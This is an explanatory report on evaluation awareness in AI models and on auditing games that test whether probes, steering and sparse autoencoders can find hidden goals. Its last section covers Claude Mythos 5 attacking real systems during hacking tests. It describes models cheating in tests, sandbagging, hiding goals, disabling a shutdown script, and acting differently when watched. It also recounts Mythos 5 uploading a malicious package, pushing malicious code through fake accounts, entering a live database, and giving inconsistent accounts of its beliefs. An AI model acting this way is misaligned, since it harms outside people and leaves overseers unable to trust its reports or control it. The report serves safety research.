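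These counts give a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted remarks about testing than Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell tests from real use when asked.

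The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. Their best reason to trust that result was that none of the models could reliably tell the simulation's transcripts from real ones. A low count of remarks about being tested would have been much weaker evidence.

The institute found a sharper contrast between Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the figures:

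| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned testing without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model, Opus 4.6, remarked on tests less often than Opus 4.5, but the comparison shows that a drop in remarks is not evidence of a drop in recognition. If the first row measured recognition exactly, Opus 4.5 would have mentioned about 88% of the tests it recognised and Opus 4.6 about 5%. The first row is not exact, because a model may work out that it was in a test only when asked.

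Even an explicit mention of an evaluation can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found reasoning in which a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" while guessing how its answer would be scored. The model may have recognised a safety test, or it may have been trying to earn the kind of reward it had received in training.

### Changing what the model has been told

The simplest way to find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with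 it.

The effect is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one line in one environment. The line might also work as a reminder to behave well. A useful control would be a line that asks the model to follow the rules but doesn't mention a test. If that line reduced cheating just as much, the original result would not show that a belief about testing was responsible.

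Researchers have also used resampling, in which they edit a model's reasoning and then restart the model. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing remarks about testing increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting such remarks from other transcripts reduced it. The effect was clear but partial, and the speaker suggests that a model may still recognise the test after the visible remarks are removed.

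Inserted remarks have the same weakness as the extra line in the prompt, because a sentence such as "this may be a test of my honesty" brings up honesty as well as testing. The effect also does not always appear. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small changes in the models' answers.

### Finding and using a direction

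To reach recognition that a model does not write down, researchers look for it in the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a method from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they calculated

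v = average of (activation for "real user" − activation for "AI evaluator")

The position of a new prompt's activation along v gives its score, and a low score means that the prompt looks like a test. Researchers can then steer the model by changing its activations as it writes:

steered activation = original activation + α × c

Here c points along v and is as long as a typical activation at that layer. A positive α pushes the model towards "real use" and suppresses the test signal, while a negative α strengthens that signal. Rerunning the evaluation with different values of α shows whether the behaviour changes.

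The direction separated test prompts from real conversations in all six open models that Heidari and colleagues examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had also found that simple probes could make this distinction.

Such a result does not show what the direction represents, because the two sets of prompts differ in subject and style as well as purpose. The test prompts came from the MASK honesty benchmark and the others from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The cues may also shift from format to context as models grow, according to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). That study measures the strength of the signal by how far the AUROC is above or below 0.5. A direction that ranked tests as more realistic than real conversations would therefore count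 as a strong signal, even though steering along it could push the model the wrong way.

Heidari and colleagues next found that the direction's score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models the best result was no better than for random directions. There was little to predict, since at least 93.9% of responses contained no sign of test awareness.

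Steering the activations towards "test" had a clearer effect, raising the models' stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So steering along a direction can make a model talk about tests even if the direction's level without steering does not show when the model has noticed one. Steering too strongly also caused damage, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

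### Models whose recognition leaves a mark

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would have behaved if it had not recognised a test, so researchers cannot check whether steering reproduces that behaviour. Hua and colleagues solved this by training a model to behave differently in tests in a known way. It wrote type hints, which are optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program, when it treated a situation as a test, but not in ordinary use. It also treated any contact with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards "real use" reduced the type hints, bringing its behaviour closer to how it had been trained to act in ordinary use.

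This is good evidence that the method can work. But type hints are harmless, and the training had linked them directly to testing. A refusal to help with a crime may depend on many other things, such as the likely harm and the user's apparent motives, and steering could affect any of them.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that had to infer from ordinary cues whether it was in a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most discussion of testing from the model's reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign to label each response without relying on what the model wrote about testing.

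The table shows how often the sign appeared, as a percentage. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam used in the hiring experiments, and HarmBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Condition | MMLU | HarmBench | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about testing | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told it is a test | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told it is not a test | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered towards "test" | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
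| Steered towards "real use" | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering with Hua and colleagues' direction nearly eliminated the sign for harmful requests and real conversations but left it on 90.6% of the exam questions, where the cues were strongest. Telling the model that it was not in a test worked in all three cases. If steering doesn't change a model's behaviour, this may be because the model still recognises the test.

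The same direction did not predict whether the sign would appear. Its score just before the model began to reason had a median AUROC of 0.485 across four datasets, slightly worse than guessing. The best of the other probes reached 0.661, and the best internal method of any kind reached 0.717. A successful intervention therefore does not show that the model itself uses that direction to register a test.

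These scores may understate how well the detectors work on ordinary models. Donnelly and colleagues built every detector on the original Qwen model, so the detectors could have missed changes made by the later training. The label is also incomplete, because the sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had mentioned exam-like questions, but not on those where it had mentioned a possible test of the model's willingness to do harm. The second kind of recognition matters more for safety tests.

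### Suppressing the signal in Claude

Anthropic has used these interventions on its models before release. Li and colleagues list the Sonnet 4.5 system card among the studies where steering or removing directions related to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is some evidence that the model's frequent remarks about testing reflect something that affects its behaviour.

Anthropic (2026) investigated the same question for Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, as quoted in the review *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the signal modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system-prompt instructions. Results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, reported a similar pattern. Suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking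 and self-preservation, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

The obvious interpretation is that these models would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic's alternative is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that the model might wonder this just as often with real users. For example, a strange cover story for a request about poisons is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or from someone planning to poison a person. If this alternative is right, suppressing the signal would remove caution that normally protects people, and the steered model would behave worse than the deployed one.

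The review suggests that this should be fairly easy to test, for example by applying the same suppression to real attempts at misuse. Suppose suppression raises cooperation from 10% to 25% in the test. If the model already cooperates with 24% of comparable real requests, and suppression barely changes that, the test was hiding a disposition to cooperate with misuse. If the rate for real requests is also 10% and also rises to 25%, suppression has removed caution that the model exercises in ordinary use. Only a developer, or someone with access to its records, could make this comparison.

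The small effects on deception are also hard to interpret. According to the review, steering Opus 4.6 reduced its stated awareness of tests but had little effect on its unstated awareness. If so, the model may still have recognised many of the tests, and the experiment cannot show that deception is independent of that recognition.

Across six steering conditions, Mythos Preview generally misbehaved more in those where it was more aware of being tested. This does not fit the simple account that recognising a test makes a model behave better. However, six conditions are few, and strong steering might have increased both awareness and misbehaviour.

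### What control directions can rule out

Any large change to a model's activations may impair it, and an impaired model may stop following its instructions or fail to refuse. A first control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length. If suppressing the test direction raises cooperation with misuse by 15 points and random directions raise it by 3 on average, general damage probably explains only a small part of the effect.

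*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions as a control when steering for properties other than test awareness. After subtracting the effect of the random directions, the average steering effect was 4.94 on a standardised scale with the original answer format and zero with the format reversed. The steering directions easily passed the random control in the original format, but their effect depended on how the answers were encoded.

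Random directions are also unlikely to match anything meaningful in the model, so they cannot show whether some other concept would produce the same effect. To test that, researchers need directions labelled with other concepts. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) made this comparison in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Strengthening features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. An experiment that used only the scheming features could have suggested a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

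*SteerCheck* (2026) addresses the same general problem of which controls researchers need before they attribute an effect to the concept a direction is labelled with. For the Claude results, the most informative controls would be directions for suspicion of the user and for concern about harm. If suppressing either raised cooperation with misuse as much as suppressing the test direction did, researchers would have little reason to single out test awareness as the cause. They should also check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks, as Donnelly and colleagues did when they chose how strongly to steer.

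### The system cards of late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model mentioned testing about as often as earlier models did. Anthropic also checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into descriptions in ordinary language. Another copy of Claude used this tool to review transcripts for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written.

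In some transcripts, the readouts indicated that the model thought it was being tested, though it never said so, and it behaved well. In others, they indicated that it thought the environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Recognising a test can therefore accompany worse behaviour as well as better, perhaps because harm in a fake environment seems not to matter. These examples do not show how common either pattern is, because they came from transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning. All the activations also came from an early version of the model.

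The readouts may also be wrong. One described a long emotional-support conversation as a graded evaluation, although nothing in it mentioned a grader. The model might have recognised a test without saying so, or the tool might have produced a plausible description of something else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

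In November, Anthropic reported a higher figure for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card. An investigator model with access to internal readouts examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice or action. The shares of transcripts that reached this score were:

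| Model | Share |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

By this definition, the score measures recognition and its influence on behaviour. But that influence is judged from a finished transcript, not tested by suppressing the signal and running the test again. A transcript counts towards the score whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers cannot tell how to adjust the other safety results.

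The cheating experiment provides a small part of what is missing, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Across peralice's whole benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in a task from an ordinary benchmark, and peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that impression is right, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate reflects how it behaves in recognisable traps and is weak evidence of whether it is more honest in general.

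## Which evidence finds a goal planted in a model?

Researchers who study test awareness, lying or bias usually have no known answer to check their findings against. They can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular goal or habit and to deny having it, then asking investigators who know nothing about the training to find it. Because the researchers can check each guess, they can use this kind of auditing game to directly compare methods that use only a model's outputs with methods that look inside it.

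### A model that wanted high scores

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, then to exploit some of those errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reprints a sample background story for such documents, in which an Oxford study finds that reward models favour behaviour that users dislike, and people share AI-written recipes that contain chocolate for no good reason.

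The trained model also exploited errors that it had only read about. It makes sense to speak of a goal and not just a set of habits because a goal predicts behaviour that nobody trained directly. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have found one effect of the goal without identifying the goal itself.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (a tool for examining a model's internals, explained below), searches of the training data and behavioural tricks.

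Access to more than conversation clearly helped, but the successful teams had both the training data and access to the model's internals. Training data is evidence about how the model was made, and it is neither behavioural nor mechanistic. It was unusually informative in this game because it included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. A team that searched for the right words could read about those errors without examining any activations.

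In 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many repeated attempts. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents.

Anthropic describes both interpretability tools and searching the training data as key to winning. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

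### Sparse autoencoders

A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. These patterns overlap and can interfere with each other, but *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that the network can avoid losing performance if each concept is rarely active. Single neurons are hard to interpret because the same neuron can be part of the patterns for several concepts.

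A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these patterns. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the features that remain:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each d is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. In the standard version, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

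|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The cross-layer transcoder behind attribution graphs involves the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. But the transcoder imitates part of a model's computation, while an SAE only describes the activations at one point in the network. An SAE can therefore show that a model represents reward models, but not how the model uses that information.

Even when every feature has a label, an auditor may face hundreds of them, most about grammar or other common matters. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked features by

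score = average activation in the chosen text × ln(1 / share of all text where the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 6 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 4. One with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 14, so the auditor sees the second feature first.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models with 14 hidden habits among them. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One habit is to flatter every user, and another is to favour Russia's interests slightly in policy discussions. A third is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else.

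Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4's behaviour, and others on 3,000 conversations that showed the habit, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They report in their project summary that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. They therefore trained every model not to confess, using either good examples alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

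The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the habit. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. The table gives the average success rate for some of these set-ups.

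| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output only | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | Output only | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations where the model writes the user's message | Output only | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words are supplied | Output only | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Output only | 30.9% |
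| Steering towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent wrote its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

The five internal tools helped only with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They raised average success on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion in batches reached 86.6%. They reduced average success by three to four points on models with the stronger training. SAEs gave little benefit overall for any type of target.

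Interpretability tools did help in particular cases. One planted habit was to express scepticism about specific laws on AI. In the easiest version of the model with this habit, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the output-only tools, the agent found the habit in 15 of 16 runs.

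Output-only tools also exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. No internal tool helped. The output-only method worked by bringing out traces of the training text, so it may work less well on a habit that did not come from a narrow set of examples.

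### When the evidence is there and the agent misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how informative each tool's output was before an agent used it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In some cases the agent hardly used the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion it never tried it. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they did not have, which led agents to pursue false leads.

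Agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE found features for the format of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The summaries described this directly, but agents still reported it as sycophancy.

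The same problem can occur with purely behavioural evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. It nearly always identified sabotage correctly in its summaries of individual conversations, but clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours.

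AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool works when one fairly weak investigator uses it. A stronger investigator might get more from SAEs, because when this one failed, it often had the relevant features on its list but did not form the right hypothesis from them.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues compared both kinds of tool on a narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another adapted its advice to the user's gender, and a third followed instructions hidden in code. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret.

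Both kinds of tool generally did better than reading the model's replies alone. The best output-only techniques, which supplied the start of a reply or had the model write the user's part, succeeded more than 90% of the time for two of the three secrets. SAEs and another internal method helped less. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same internal readings from the models before they were trained on the secrets. Those readings mostly gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the training.

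A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without retrieving it, in which case the secret is stored in the weights but absent from the activations. Finding no secret in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, unless the auditor has put it in a situation that requires the hidden knowledge.

### Hits and false alarms

The likelihood ratio of a warning is the method's hit rate on models with a planted goal divided by its false-alarm rate on models without one.

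Treutlein and colleagues' audit provides both rates, and so does a game from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). It also trained three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, a second team analysed transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes for deception. It caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three decoys.

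With so few models, raw rates such as 0 out of 2 are misleading, because they imply that false alarms never happen. A simple correction adds one to the number of warnings and two to the number of models:

| Audit | Planted models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Corrected rates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.80 and 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.6 |

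Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A warning from the first audit would raise this estimate to about 26%, and the absence of a warning would lower it to about 3%. A warning from the second audit would lower the estimate from 10% to about 6%, because that team flagged harmless models more often than models with a hidden goal.

These figures only illustrate the method. Taylor and colleagues say their game was too small to estimate detection rates. The two audits also differed greatly in difficulty, because Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did not try to hide, whereas Taylor's first team designed its models to fool the second. For example, the probes correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model, but the decoys' odd behaviour also triggered them.

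AuditBench reports hit rates for many more models but no matching false-alarm rates. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it would also list ten habits for an ordinary model. A 58% hit rate would be 11.6 times the false-alarm rate if the agent wrongly listed a given habit for 5% of ordinary models, but only twice the false-alarm rate if it did so for 29%. For a vague habit such as flattery, the ratio is probably closer to 2.

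The ratio also depends on how researchers planted the habit. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on AuditBench's easiest group of models and 22.2% on its hardest. If the false-alarm rate were 10% in both groups, the ratio would be about 5 for the easiest group and about 2 for the hardest. An auditor looking for a goal that arose in ordinary training cannot know which figure is closer to the true ratio, or whether the true ratio lies outside this range.

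### Are planted goals easier to find?

Some evidence suggests that narrow training can make planted goals artificially easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues and Cywiński and colleagues both cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, which found that such training leaves clear traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an early draft, when they trained two of their types of model without any unrelated conversations. The activations became biased towards the secret, which made internal tools "unrealistically effective" on the model with the secret word. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much ordinary chat as secret material.

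Planted goals may also be harder to find than goals a model develops by itself. Researchers train these models specifically to resist questioning, which ordinary training may not do. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models had no need to reason about when to underperform, so an auditor could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that developed the same strategy by itself might write it down, but it might also adapt when someone tried to bring out its full abilities.

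Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated system searched models' responses for unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake, and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case to see which prompt changes affected it. Another model then predicted whether a given change would affect the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour, but here none improved on reading the transcript alone.

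The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that the first had caused the second. This is a good reason to doubt causal claims based only on internal readings. It is less direct evidence about planted goals because the task also differed: AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown habit, while Karvonen and colleagues' predictor knew the behaviour and had to identify its cause. Most of the behaviours were also much simpler than a hidden goal.

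Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried one method on both planted and natural behaviour. They trained a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share p of its adjustable parameters change. Their hypothesis was that a model that already had the behaviour would learn to show it more easily. They measured

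recovered share = behaviour score when only p can change ÷ score when everything can change

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden habits. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Earlier researchers had found prompts that triggered this habit but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours.

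This comes close to testing for a masked disposition, because the difference can appear even if the auditor never finds the situation that triggers the behaviour. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the behaviour is, and the result depends on p. Kane and colleagues report that, for expressions of distress by another model, Gemma, 5% was enough in one comparison but 15–25% was needed in another. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

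### Full understanding or useful results?

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, whose earlier work found the "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello network, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges methods by measuring their results on related tasks that can be tested today.

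*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team's own account, gives SAEs as a main reason. The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs copy activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how accurate a copy had to be to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and cites the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' game as an example.

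Simpler methods had meanwhile produced results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations. SAEs did no better at this than ordinary steering. DeepMind's researchers read Gemini's reasoning to find out why it sometimes disabled a shutdown script. They suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause, and found that it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

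Critics object to the way this approach measures progress. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when internal methods have to compete with output-only methods that take fewer resources, only the work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it produces understanding. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should continue with open-ended science, and others have done so. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), for instance, includes work on a new kind of SAE.

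AuditBench supports DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first, but its scoring favours them because a run succeeds as soon as one guess matches the planted habit. A developer about to release a model also needs to know whether it has any other hidden goals, and no method in these games can rule them out. A complete account of the model's computation could in principle rule them out, which is the best argument for continuing to pursue one. Nobody has come close to producing such an account for a large model.

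## What did Claude Mythos 5 believe when it attacked real systems?

Researchers who plant a goal in a model can check their conclusions against what they did in training, but they can't do this when a model does something nobody expected. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people and companies in two tests of its hacking ability, and in both it wrote that its targets were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken, but correcting the mistake would have prevented the attacks only if it was unwilling to attack real targets.

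Both tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. In both, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The incidents differ in other ways:

| | Package incident | Maintainer incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Anthropic, using an exercise built by a partner | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
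| Internet access | Open by mistake, although the prompt said there was none | Open deliberately |
| Attack | Uploading a malicious package to a public software repository | Pressing a software developer to accept malicious code |
| Result | 15 outside systems installed the package | The developer did not accept the code |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the package incident. Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of almost 1,900. By action 70 it had decided to attack through PyPI, the repository most people use to install Python software, and it spent most of the run trying to upload its package there. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them. One of the systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.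 PyPI removed the package within an hour.

In the maintainer incident, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed, then chose a software project whose maintainer (its developer) had no connection to the test. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press for approval. When someone pointed out problems in the code, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious part back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found no real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs in these tests.

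### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic disclosed the package incident and two others, which involved different models, on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It described all three as closer to operational failures, and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude regularly wrote this in its chain of thought.

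In September, Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and had since analysed them more thoroughly. It now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even if this could cause harm. AISI calls something much the same as biased reasoning "motivated reasoning".

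AISI had been more cautious about the maintainer incident from the start. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers in August as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

### The same outputs in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing fresh instances of the model the tool outputs from the package incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly described the output as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning for only 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

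One of the rare exceptions came at action 81, when Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The gap between 79% and 1% partly reflects how Anthropic measured the two figures. The fresh instances answered a direct question, while the figure for the run counts only the model's unprompted remarks. The fresh instances also lacked the false information that the exercise had no internet access, which Mythos 5 had some reason to trust. Anthropic adds that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may tend to assume that they are in a simulation when they are uncertain.

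However, enough contrary evidence should outweigh even a strong initial reason to believe in a simulation. Suppose the prompt and the model's training justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Seven independent outputs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply the odds of reality by 2⁷, or 128, making reality slightly more likely, at 128 to 99. The outputs in the run were not fully independent, because a single, very detailed simulation could explain many of them at once. But Mythos 5 explained almost everything this way. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

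Its answers to questions also changed in the wrong direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to uploading the package, about 15% by action 250, and near zero when it published the package. The rate then jumped to about 40% after the software compacted the transcript, replacing the earlier record with a summary to save space. No new evidence about the internet arrived at that moment, so the model's answers depended on something besides the evidence.

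The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After the researchers challenged it, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

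These contradictions show that at least some of the answers were not honest reports of a belief, but not which ones. A model that tends to agree with its questioner might also admit to harm it had not considered until asked.

### Changing the evidence

Asking a model about its targets shows what it says about them, but not whether its view of them affects its actions. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Its researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more or less real, for example by adding details of security certificates, and then restarted the model. They did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload.

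At action 67, signs that the setting was real raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. It acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant for the exercise) about 45% of the time whether the signs pointed to reality, pointed to a simulation or were left unchanged. At action 58, the rate was between about 74% and 89% in all three conditions, with no significant difference between them.

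A more explicit edit did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route in every run. Anthropic added one line to a tool's output stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of runs, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

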